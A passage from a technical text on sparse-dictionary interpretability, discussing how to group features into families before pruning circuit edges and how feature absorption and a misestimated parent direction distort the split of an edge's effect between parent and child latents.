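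Researchers can meet some of these requirements without new experiments. They can group features into families before pruning and apply the threshold to each family's total effect, which would have kept all ten siblings in the earlier example. They can also report the range of the members' effects beside the total, so readers can see whether any have opposite signs. These steps matter most for wide, very sparse dictionaries, where absorption and splitting are most common.

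A family total cannot separate the general feature's effect from the specific feature's. In the worked example, the total is 4 in both dictionaries, but only the dictionary with separate latents shows that 3 of the 4 comes from the parent. To recover the 3 from the absorbing child, a researcher has to divide the child's direction into a part along the parent's direction and a remainder, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short". The two parts contribute the correct 3 and 1 to the edge.

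The result depends heavily on getting the parent's direction right. A narrow dictionary that merges correlated features can tilt the parent latent about 13 degrees toward the child's direction. If a researcher took the parent's direction from that latent, the same edge of 4 would divide into about 3.8 for the parent and 0.2 for the child. This small error would remove most of the child's apparent effect without changing the family total.
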